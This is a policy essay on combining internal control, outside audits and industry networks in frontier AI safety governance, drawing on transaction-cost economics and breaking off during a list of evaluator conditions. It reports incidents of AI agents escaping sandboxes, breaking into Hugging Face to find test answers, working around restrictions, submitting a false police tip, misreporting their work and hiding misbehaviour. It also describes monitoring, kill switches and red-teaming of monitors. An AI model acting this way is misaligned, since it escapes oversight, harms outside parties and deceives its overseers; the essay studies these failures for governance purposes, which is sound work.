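# Combining Internal, Contractual and Network Mechanisms in Frontier AI Safety Governance

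## Three ways to govern a relationship: command, contract and network

Frontier AI safety governance is the set of rules, institutions and working habits meant to keep the most capable AI systems from causing serious harm. Laws and regulators supply part of it. Much of the rest is private, consisting of what the companies that train these systems do internally, what they agree with outside checkers, and what they arrange with one another. Companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are called frontier developers.

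Private safety arrangements rest on three mechanisms. Hierarchy is governance by authority inside one organisation, where managers can give orders and settle disputes, as when a chief executive stops a training run. Contractual governance works through negotiated, enforceable terms between separate organisations. For example, a developer might pay an outside firm to check its safety tests. A network is a set of separate organisations that coordinate through repeated dealing, reputation and shared norms, such as rival developers who warn one another about a new way to bypass their models' safeguards. Economists and sociologists worked out these distinctions for ordinary businesses, such as builders and their subcontractors, long before anyone applied them to AI.

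### Why firms exist

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist at all, a question economists had mostly passed over. The textbooks of his day described an economy that coordinates itself through prices. If labour earns more in one use than in another, workers move until the gap closes. Coase observed that this description fails inside a company, where a workman moves from department Y to department X "because he is ordered to do so". If prices can direct production without any organisation, the use of planning inside firms needs an explanation.

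Coase argued that firms exist because using the market has costs. A buyer has to find out the relevant prices, then negotiate and conclude a separate contract for each exchange. Later economists called these transaction costs, a term that covers the costs of finding partners, agreeing terms, monitoring and settling disputes. A firm saves some of these costs by replacing many contracts with one, in which the employee agrees, in return for pay, to obey the employer's directions within certain limits. The contract need only state those limits.

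This open-endedness is most useful when the buyer cannot foresee what to ask for, which becomes more likely the longer a contract runs. The buyer cares a good deal which of several tasks the supplier does but does not yet know which it will need, and the supplier may not have a strong preference. So the two sides agree on the limits, and the buyer fills in the details later. Coase thought this mattered more for labour than for goods, because a buyer can usually specify the main features of goods at the start.

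Coase also considered other explanations for why firms exist. One was that people might like working under a boss, but the common wish to be one's own master suggested the opposite. Another was public rules such as a sales tax, which gives companies a reason to grow because it applies to exchanges between firms but not to the same exchanges within one. He doubted that such rules had created firms, but accepted that they could make existing ones larger.

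### Matching the form to the transaction

For decades, Coase's idea had the flaw that anyone could think up a transaction cost to explain any arrangement after the fact. The concept therefore acquired a "well deserved bad name", a phrase that Oliver Williamson quoted with some sympathy in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009). Williamson addressed the flaw by naming in advance the features of a transaction that make one form of governance cheaper than another.

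Williamson assumed that people are rational only within limits, so every complex contract has gaps. He also assumed that some people will sometimes exploit a gap when the stakes are high enough, which he called opportunism. Most of the trouble therefore comes after signing, when something unforeseen happens and the parties have to adjust. Williamson saw this kind of adaptation as the main purpose of economic organisation.

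Williamson (2002), in *The Theory of the Firm as Governance Structure*, listed three features of a transaction that bear on the choice:

- **Asset specificity** is how much an investment loses value outside one particular relationship. A die that stamps one customer's distinctive metal part is worth little to anybody else, and so is much of what staff learn by working on one customer's systems.
- **Uncertainty** concerns the disturbances that may upset the arrangement and call for adjustment.
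- **Frequency** is how often the transaction recurs. Repetition gives reputation more force, and it spreads the cost of any special machinery for managing the relationship.

Asset specificity is the most important factor in the theory because it changes the bargaining position of both sides over time. A buyer may begin with many qualified suppliers to choose from. Once one of them has built the special equipment and learned the job, the buyer cannot easily go elsewhere and the supplier cannot easily sell to others. Each can then hold the other up for better terms. Williamson called this shift from competition to mutual dependence the fundamental transformation.

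Williamson's *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* takes uncertainty as given and uses the other two features, how often a purchase recurs and how specialised it is, to predict how companies will organise it. Companies buy standard equipment or material on the open market, however often they need it, because either side can walk away. A customised machine or a new plant is too specialised for the market and bought too rarely to justify a permanent apparatus, so the parties write a contract and call in a third person to settle disputes or judge performance. In construction, this is often the architect, a relatively independent expert. Regular purchases of customised material support a long-term relationship between two companies that stay independent. Where the material passes constantly between neighbouring stages of production that depend heavily on one another, Williamson expected one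 owner to take over both.

This scheme has been tested extensively by the standards of the field. In his Nobel lecture, Williamson cited a review that counted more than 800 empirical tests by 2006 and found them broadly supportive. These studies test whether companies choose the form that suits the transaction. They provide little evidence on whether that form also protects people outside the transaction, such as the neighbours of a chemical plant, whose safety is a concern of safety governance.

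### What command and contract do well and badly

Williamson compared markets and hierarchies on the strength of their incentives, the extent of administrative control, and the law that governs disputes. Markets provide strong incentives and access to the courts but little administrative control, while hierarchies are the opposite on all three.

An independent supplier keeps what it earns, so it has a strong incentive to work efficiently. But its customer cannot order it to do anything that the contract leaves out. When circumstances change, both sides have to agree on how to adjust, and their interests usually differ. Delivery dates and order sizes are easier to adjust than prices. Williamson pointed out that a price change takes from one side what it gives to the other, whereas a later delivery date or a larger order need not. He added that an outside event is a more believable reason for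 changing delivery or quantity than for changing price. Companies seldom run a working relationship by the letter of the contract, but the possibility of a lawsuit limits how far either can threaten the other.

Inside a firm, a manager can change the plan. Courts generally refuse to hear disputes between departments over costs, delays or quality unless someone shows fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest, so the firm becomes, as Williamson put it, its own court of ultimate appeal. That makes hierarchy good at quick, coordinated responses to events nobody planned for. But people in a large organisation have weaker incentives and put more of their energy into procedure and internal politics.

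Williamson explains why a large firm cannot get the best of both by buying a supplier, letting it run exactly as before, and stepping in only when that would help. This is one of the more useful parts of the theory for anyone interested in safety. The new owner has to promise to leave the unit's earnings alone and to use authority only when it brings a net benefit. But the owner also controls the accounts, can shift costs and profits between units, and decides whether a benefit exists. The promise is not self-enforcing, so it would need an impartial judge who can see everything that both sides see.

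A credible commitment is a promise backed by something that would penalize the promiser for breaking it. A chain of command has trouble producing one on its own. For example, a chief executive who promises independence to an in-house safety team also sets the team's budget and hears its complaints.

### Powell's case for networks as a separate form

Many businesses work together without relying on orders or close attention to written terms. The sociologist Walter Powell collected examples from construction, publishing, film and high technology. In a study of homebuilding in Massachusetts, the organisational scholar Robert Eccles found that general contractors seldom used more than two or three subcontractors in any trade, even in years when they had many projects and plenty of alternatives. Most of the contracts had fixed prices, which give subcontractors a reason to skimp, but their long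 association with the contractors removed much of the need for costly supervision.

Powell (1990), in *Neither Market nor Hierarchy*, argued that networks work differently from both markets and hierarchies. The partners depend on resources that others control, and each gives up the right to pursue its interests at the others' expense. They do not settle accounts after every exchange, and an outstanding favour gives them a reason to meet again. A partner that behaves badly loses standing, and the law is rarely involved.

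Other writers had placed economic exchange on a line, with one-off market deals at one end, centralised firms at the other, and everything else in between. Powell had once described the middle cases as mixtures. He gave up that view partly because the line implies that markets came first and other forms grew out of them, whereas much of commercial history consists of family businesses, guilds and cartels with porous boundaries. He also thought the line hid the role of reciprocity. Reciprocity holds the middle cases together, and it is not a mixture of price and authority.

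Networks are especially good at moving knowledge. People most trust information from someone they have dealt with before, and prices and reports up the chain of command convey technical know-how poorly. *Market, Hierarchy, and Trust*, a later review of trends in work and business relations, similarly presents price and authority as relatively ineffective, compared with trust, at handling assets that consist of knowledge. But Powell also saw drawbacks in networks. They can shut out newcomers through unwritten rules, they influence who competes with whom, and every member loses some power over its own future. Ties that took years to build are hard to drop when conditions change.

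Set side by side, the accounts of Williamson and Powell give this comparison:

| | Contract | Hierarchy | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Strong; each side keeps what it earns | Weaker; pay depends less on results | Shared gains and the prospect of future dealings |
| Control | Neither side can command the other | Managers direct the work | Mutual dependence, with nobody in charge |
| Adapting to surprises | Quick if each can act alone, slow if both must agree | By order | By continuing discussion; changing partners is hard |
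| Settling disputes | Bargaining, arbitration, then the courts | A manager decides and courts mostly stay out | Reciprocity and reputation |
| Typical weakness | Gaps that one side can exploit | Bureaucracy, and promises that managers can break | Exclusion of outsiders and weak means of compulsion |

Not everyone accepts that networks are a separate form of governance. Powell reported that Eccles and the sociologist Mark Granovetter had both told him that every form of exchange contains elements of all three. Ménard (2021), in *Hybrids*, counted information-sharing networks as a loose kind of hybrid, and his examples included the Boston biotechnology firms that Powell had studied. The disagreement is partly about labels, but Powell's distinction is still worth keeping for safety purposes because it directs attention to what happens when somebody breaks the rules. The injured party to a contract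 can go to court and a boss can dismiss an employee, but the members of a network can do little more than think less of the offender and stop cooperating.

### Hybrids and plural forms

One way to combine these mechanisms is a hybrid, which mixes features of market and hierarchy within one relationship. In a franchise, for example, a local owner runs a restaurant as a separate business and keeps its profits, but pays the chain a share of sales, buys from approved suppliers and accepts the chain's quality checks. Ménard defined hybrids as arrangements in which the parties remain legally distinct while pooling some of their decisions. Neither party can change the arrangement alone, as a buyer in an open market can, or simply order the other to change.

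A plural form is the use of different governance mechanisms side by side for the same function. For example, a restaurant chain has a plural form if it owns some of its outlets and franchises others. Each outlet has one kind of relationship with the head office, so the combination exists only at the level of the chain. Ménard noted that scholars also apply the term to an industry in which firms and hybrids compete, but the single-company sense is the one that fits a developer with several checks on its own work. He considered it unsettled whether such combinations last or are a step toward a single form, and later studies of plural forms have examined this question.

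### The actors in frontier AI

Developers hold the models, the computers and most of the information. Each is a hierarchy with a board, executives and usually some safety staff. Executives can delay a release or reassign a team without outside approval.

Other organisations check developers' work. An outside auditor independently examines a developer's safety claims and practices against stated criteria. An evaluator mainly tests models, for instance to see whether a model can carry out a cyberattack or will deceive its users. METR and Apollo Research are non-governmental organisations known for this work. Auditors and evaluators normally negotiate terms with developers on access, confidentiality and publication, so the relationship is contractual.

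The relationship between a developer and an outside evaluator is not always purely contractual. An embedded evaluator, whose staff work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, has a hybrid relationship with its host. A developer that runs an internal audit team and also hires an outside one for the same task uses a plural form of governance. Williamson's concept of asset specificity also applies, because an auditor who has spent a year learning one developer's systems is expensive to replace, and much of that knowledge is of no use to other clients.

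The remaining private arrangements link developers to one another through industry associations, joint work on technical standards, and the informal contacts of researchers who have worked at several companies. Most of these are networks in Powell's sense, because no member can command another. A self-regulatory organisation, which an industry runs or funds, goes further by setting rules for its members and penalising violations, sometimes under government supervision. Governments are outside all these arrangements but can shape them, much as the sales tax in Coase's example affects the size of firms.

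Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" that, on December 3, 2026, the White House said Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, under a voluntary accord from September. This made the question of how to combine the mechanisms pressing. The companies, which have very capable models or the chips to train them, had four weeks to combine command, through the internal teams, with contract, through the auditors, while still competing with one another.

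## The case for relying on the developer's own chain of command

The case for relying mainly on internal control starts from the fact that hardly anyone except the developer can watch a frontier model while it trains. Much of the danger now arises before release, while a company is training a model, testing it or letting its own staff use it, and a check at release comes too late for that. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, and the model chiefly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

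OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) illustrates how closely a developer can monitor its own models. Small detectors check a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning, its tool use and the whole course of the task. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. An outside body would need constant access to the developer's machines to do the same, and it could not order the company to pay for it.

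Some of what a developer knows is never written down. The people who built a training environment can tell a harmless software quirk from behaviour they have not seen before. Powell argues that reports convey technical know-how poorly, and an auditor might need months to know one company's systems as well.

A chain of command can also respond quickly to events that nobody planned for, an advantage Williamson saw in hierarchy, and AI training produces many such events. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Engineers then reviewed the workloads one at a time and decided which could resume. Two companies could hardly have written those steps into a contract beforehand.

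A developer may or may not use these abilities, depending on the company's internal rules and on who has a reason to follow them.

### Thresholds, safety cases and the route to the board

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, a document that names the capabilities the company considers dangerous and the safeguards it will put in place if a model acquires them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists other features that these documents tend to share, including a timetable for testing, conditions for halting development and some oversight of the company's compliance. Frameworks are attractive because the company makes the hard decision before it has a finished model and a launch date.

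OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the High level could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and the company must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create new ways of causing severe harm, and the safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not the company plans a release.

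The thresholds have changed a developer's practice at least once. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It then extended monitoring from training and testing to every use of the model with tools.

When a model crosses a threshold, the company needs an argument for going ahead. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases are well established in industries such as nuclear power. Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report along these lines, arguing that its models of that summer posed no significant risk of acting on their own in ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe. METR and an internal team whose job is to challenge such arguments both reviewed the report. OpenAI is more guarded about the method. The Indian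 Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quoted the company calling safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitting that it could not easily make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

Jonas Schuett's *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023) applied to AI companies a framework that banks and other large companies use to divide responsibility for risk. The researchers and product managers who build an AI model would form the first line and own its risks. Specialists in risk, safety and compliance would form the second, advising and challenging the first. Internal audit, the third line, would report to the board on whether the first two were doing their jobs. Schuett thought this could expose risks that nobody was covering and give directors a source of information besides the executives they supervise.

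A British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the model had given banks a misplaced sense of security, partly because the staff who brought in revenue had more standing than the staff who checked them.

At OpenAI, safety findings go up through the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company that recommends what safeguards a model needs. Executives can accept or reject the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. The committee can also delay a release until the company meets its safety criteria, as Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reported when OpenAI announced the power. A safety team that loses an argument with executives can therefore take its case to the committee. But the committee's part-time directors depend on what others tell them, a problem that Schuett's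 internal audit team would address.

### OpenAI's reviews, halt orders and pauses

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, divides a model's life into three stages:

1. **Research.** The model trains and runs in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, with no live internet access. The company is least sure of the model's behaviour at this stage, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It also sets teams of its strongest models to look for ways out.
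2. **Internal deployment.** Employees use the model for practical work. They can give it access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its code, as ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* noted in its summary. More now depends on the model's training to behave as intended and on real-time monitoring.
3. **External deployment.** The model becomes available to customers.

OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The text is less definite about who makes the final decision, saying only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee.

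Internal deployment causes problems. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused its use by staff and added a monitor that can interrupt a session and ask the user to review it.

The halt system, called Control Room, dates from earlier in November. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. A researcher who starts a job gets an identification number for it. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If someone orders a stop, Control Room withdraws the permission and the model produces nothing more for that job. This takes up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, it denies every request. OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the model because research code is scattered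 and changes often, so the company could not trust each job to shut itself down. Any research job in which a model acts as an agent, carrying out a task with some independence, must also have an approved safety case.

A monitoring system can issue the stop order without waiting for a person. Still, the 35 seconds start only when the order arrives. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* pointed out that OpenAI had not published how often it had used the system or how many stops were false alarms.

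An incident on September 20 shows why the time before the order matters. During a training run, an agent found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The first assumption was wrong, but monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, as Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported.

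The run should have stopped automatically but did not, which left staff confused about whether to stop it. Somebody ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer had acknowledged the alert. In August, OpenAI had told staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. The delay in September was therefore in the chain of command, whose main advantage is supposed to be speed. Control Room fixes the mechanical half of the problem but does not help people who are unsure whether to give the order.

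OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. Training resumed on October 1 without live internet access. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* counted this as the company's second pause in three months. In the earlier one, announced on August 18, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold.

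Around the end of September, the company cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model had been less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to press ahead without the user's permission. The pauses and the cancelled release are the best evidence for relying on internal control, because they delayed valuable products and OpenAI presented them as its own decisions.

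### The Hugging Face incident

The first evidence on the other side is the incident that made the pauses necessary. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, under weaker safeguards than its public products have. Agents escaped their isolated environment, shared their discoveries through an unapproved channel, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test.

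OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May one internal team saw an agent taking part in the unapproved message exchange and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with an outage that the agents caused in early July did not know about the messages. They treated the outage as a security fault, had it repaired and let the tests resume, and within days agents were back on the internet. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, and its staff realized the next day that its own models were responsible.

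OpenAI already had tools that could have caught this. It was monitoring the reasoning of models in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these tests. It later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded system, which raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The replay was easier than live detection, because by then the company knew what it was looking for. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software around its public chatbot could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this kind of test. These results suggest that the company had left its riskiest work outside its normal protection, which managers can correct by ordering a change.

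Outside critics had drawn a similar but less comforting lesson about coverage. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, wrote that the case showed models running without guardrails inside AI companies, where outsiders would not ordinarily see them. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, a spokesperson told ABC News that the incident was serious but that the lawsuit was "completely without merit".

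OpenAI accepted much of the blame, saying that the incident should never have occurred and that it should have responded faster to some early signals. It promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. Although OpenAI had thousands of employees and a published safety framework, it had apparently not made these points clear enough before July.

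### Anthropic's incidents and the two-month delay

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Fortune (2026) reported that the company examined 141,006 test sessions and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet from a test environment and gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest was in April. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, once it saw what the transcripts contained. It later announced that it had also briefly paused some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

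The Decoder reported that Anthropic at first blamed human error in setting up the tests and argued that the models had reasonably mistaken real systems for simulations. Over the summer, Anthropic reached a harsher assessment. It found that in the most troubling case the environment had contained clear evidence that it was real, and that the model still attacked when researchers edited the transcript to make this plainer. Anthropic published the transcript so that others could check the analysis. The company deserves credit for correcting itself, but its first verdict on its own conduct was too lenient.

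On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published a wider report on unintended actions, several of them on websites run by US federal, state and local agencies. Claude had submitted real forms when it should not have, obtained public data without paying the usual fee, and exploited a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation. Anthropic called most of this "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given.

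The case that drew most attention involved a police website in Philadelphia. Anthropic had instructed a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. The instructions prohibited logging in and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. On July 18 the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide, written as if by a possible witness. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reported that, in Anthropic's view, the model seemed to be producing sample text and not trying to deceive anyone.

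Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reported that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The department called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Detection took 72 days, and notifying the police took another nine. The website's filter had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. The police had it in their records, but they did not know that an AI model had written it until Anthropic told them. The episode supports the claim that only the developer can see what its models do, but it also shows that a problem can go unnoticed for more than two months when the developer is not looking.

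Anthropic said that the incidents had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than those it had reported in July and September. It ended the automated test and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* reports that the company also tried new tools that detect and block such actions, and that these stopped every reported case. Like OpenAI's replay, this was a favourable test. Of all the incidents at both companies, the only one a developer is known to have caught within an hour is the September one at OpenAI, where live monitoring was running.

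### Who reports bad news

Monitoring helps only if somebody acts on what it finds, and people inside a company may have reasons not to push for action. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said in a post on X that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he had been told it was because of how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident.

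A Wall Street Journal account, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, added that OpenAI suspected a leak about the internal design of its models. The three denied leaking and said they had never received a written explanation. They had also been warning colleagues about new designs that could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

In a reply that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* printed in full, OpenAI said, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns." It also said that it was finalising contracts to place outside assessors inside the company. A developer has good reason to protect its designs. When Anthropic gave METR staff access close to that of employees, it left model architectures off the list of things its own staff could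 share.

An outsider cannot tell who is right because the employer holds the evidence. Williamson found this weakness in promises made within a firm, where the party that made the promise also decides whether it has kept it. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, other researchers with bad news may now wonder which conversations are safe. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reported Wang's worry that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

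OpenAI attributes the lost warning to weak procedures for passing concerns upward, and better procedures can fix that. Fear was probably not the problem in May, but better procedures are less likely to help an employee who expects to be punished for using them.

### Commercial pressure and the clauses about rivals

Executives are under pressure too. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to assess its most powerful models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One tester called this reckless. OpenAI said that automated tools and tests on near-final models kept safety a priority, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. The sums at stake have grown since then. Forkast reported that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic was aiming for a stock market listing at a valuation of about $965 billion.

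The frameworks allow for competition between developers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once included a similar clause, saying the company might lower its safeguards because its own contribution to the risk would be small. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separated the measures Anthropic would take whatever its rivals did from stricter ones it recommended for the whole industry.

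A reasonable argument for such clauses is that if a dangerous capability is already freely available, a careful company that holds back prevents little harm and loses ground to a careless one. But the company that wants to relax its safeguards also judges whether the conditions are met. And if several developers have similar clauses, one careless release could lead all of them to loosen their rules.

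Events in 2026 went better than these clauses might suggest. OpenAI paused in August without waiting for its rivals to slow down, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the pause with Meta's acceleration. But Mowshowitz, who wanted Anthropic to respond to the GPT-6.1 decision by holding back its own larger models, argued that Anthropic could do so because it was ahead. A company that was falling behind would give up more by showing the same restraint, and none of the 2026 pauses tested that case.

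OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The clause about rivals may therefore change or disappear. OpenAI keeps a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal duties in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework is the company's own document, and OpenAI can revise the thresholds without asking anyone outside the company.

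## The case for outside auditors under contract

The case for outside auditors is that someone other than the developer should judge whether it follows its own safety rules. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a developer's safety claims should be believed only if independent experts with deep access to confidential information have checked them. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI for seven years and now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which he launched in January 2026. He told *Fortune* that nobody was forcing AI companies to work with outside experts and that "they kind of write their own rules".

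Customers, insurers, investors and governments bear the consequences of a developer's decisions but see little of how it builds and tests its models. Publishing more would only partly help, because some details ought to stay confidential and others require expertise to interpret. Financial auditors deal with the same problem by reading a company's private records and publishing an opinion on them. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to work much the same way.

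Developers currently do most of the checking themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models, and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and some had funding from the developers whose models they helped evaluate.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company. An auditor would look at deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. In each area, the auditor would check the company's claims and compare the company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Tests of released products are too narrow because a model can do harm without reaching a customer, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

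Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in its conclusion. But developers accept part of the argument. Their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, says that outside assessments can bring fresh perspectives and independent methods, and complement internal safety processes without replacing them.

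### How much an audit can establish

Audits differ in how much the auditor can see and how much it has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference plain to readers of an audit report:

- AAL-1 matches the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information that the company provides, and their conclusions mainly concern one particular system.
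- AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. Auditors look at risks across the company as well as in a single model.
- AAL-3 takes still fewer assumptions for granted, across the full range of the company's relevant systems, processes and risks.
- AAL-4 would allow auditors to rule out any significant deception by the company.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for leading companies. Nobody can yet audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4. To reach AAL-4, for example, an auditor would have to be sure that the company had not left a training run off the list it provided.

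Auditors should get more access at higher audit levels. This may include the inner workings of models, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. The company could show its most sensitive material to a few auditors on its own premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or let an AI system summarise data that no outsider may read. Auditors would choose their own measures and criteria. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

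How long a finding should remain valid is harder to settle, because it can become misleading within weeks if the company changes the model. Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each finding and withdraw the finding when those conditions no longer hold. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as safety culture at intervals, return after a major release or serious incident, and monitor the rest automatically. Actual reviews have been much more limited. Some outside reviewers have had no access before a release, others have had less than a week, and a few have had more than 20 working days.

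The lower levels also depend on the company's honesty. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of its models acting on their own, it had to assume that the company gave many of its answers in good faith. METR did not expect its methods to work against a developer that was trying to game the review.

### What outside checks have turned up

Even so, outsiders have found problems that developers missed, including some in the automated monitoring that the case for internal control relies on. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. In the autumn, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result.

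Outsiders can also catch weak arguments. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) judged part of that case inadequate. It also found that one person in a staff survey had never directly answered the question Anthropic was relying on. An outsider could not have found this without seeing the survey responses.

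Auditors also need to be persistent. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the investigation was planned for two days but took six, over three visits. The researchers pointed out gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If they had kept to the original schedule, they would have had to write their report from a partial record.

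However, an auditor cannot do better than the available tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to ensure results mean much outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems become more complex. A model may therefore do something unexpected in use even if an audit confirms that the company tested it properly and reported the results honestly.

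### Why evaluators want to work inside

One response to the weakness of tests is to give evaluators access to more than a finished model's answers. Apollo Research (2026) argues for this because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested and behave better as a result. A model that could also deceive might look harmless in every test and act differently afterwards. An evaluator who can examine the model's internal workings has a better chance of noticing this.

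Timing is another reason to contract outside auditors. Companies used to call in evaluators after most of the training, shortly before release. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* explains that this is too late to catch problems that arise in training or when staff use the model. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, had begun to leave instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and misbehaviour from users.

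Apollo Research also argues that developers know their own training runs best, but that detecting scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend, takes different skills from building products. An outside organisation can gather the specialists and spread their work over several developers, though Apollo accepts that this works only if outside assessment becomes normal practice across the industry. The organisation can also read sensitive material and publish only its conclusion, which makes a developer's claim more credible without revealing secrets.

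Many researchers, including those at Apollo, believe that outside evaluators embedded at OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. This is plausible but uncertain, because the evaluators would have helped only if their agreement covered the tests involved. OpenAI's own monitoring did not cover those tests.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators in an essay on September 12, 2026, and Sam Altman, his counterpart at OpenAI, promised them too. On September 18 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The forum is an association of twelve research organisations that evaluate AI. The signatories, who numbered over 200 by October, set five conditions:

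1. Evaluators control what they write and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer does not own or govern them, has no other significant commercial business with them, and does not make any payment depend on their findings.
2. Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them publish their disagreements.
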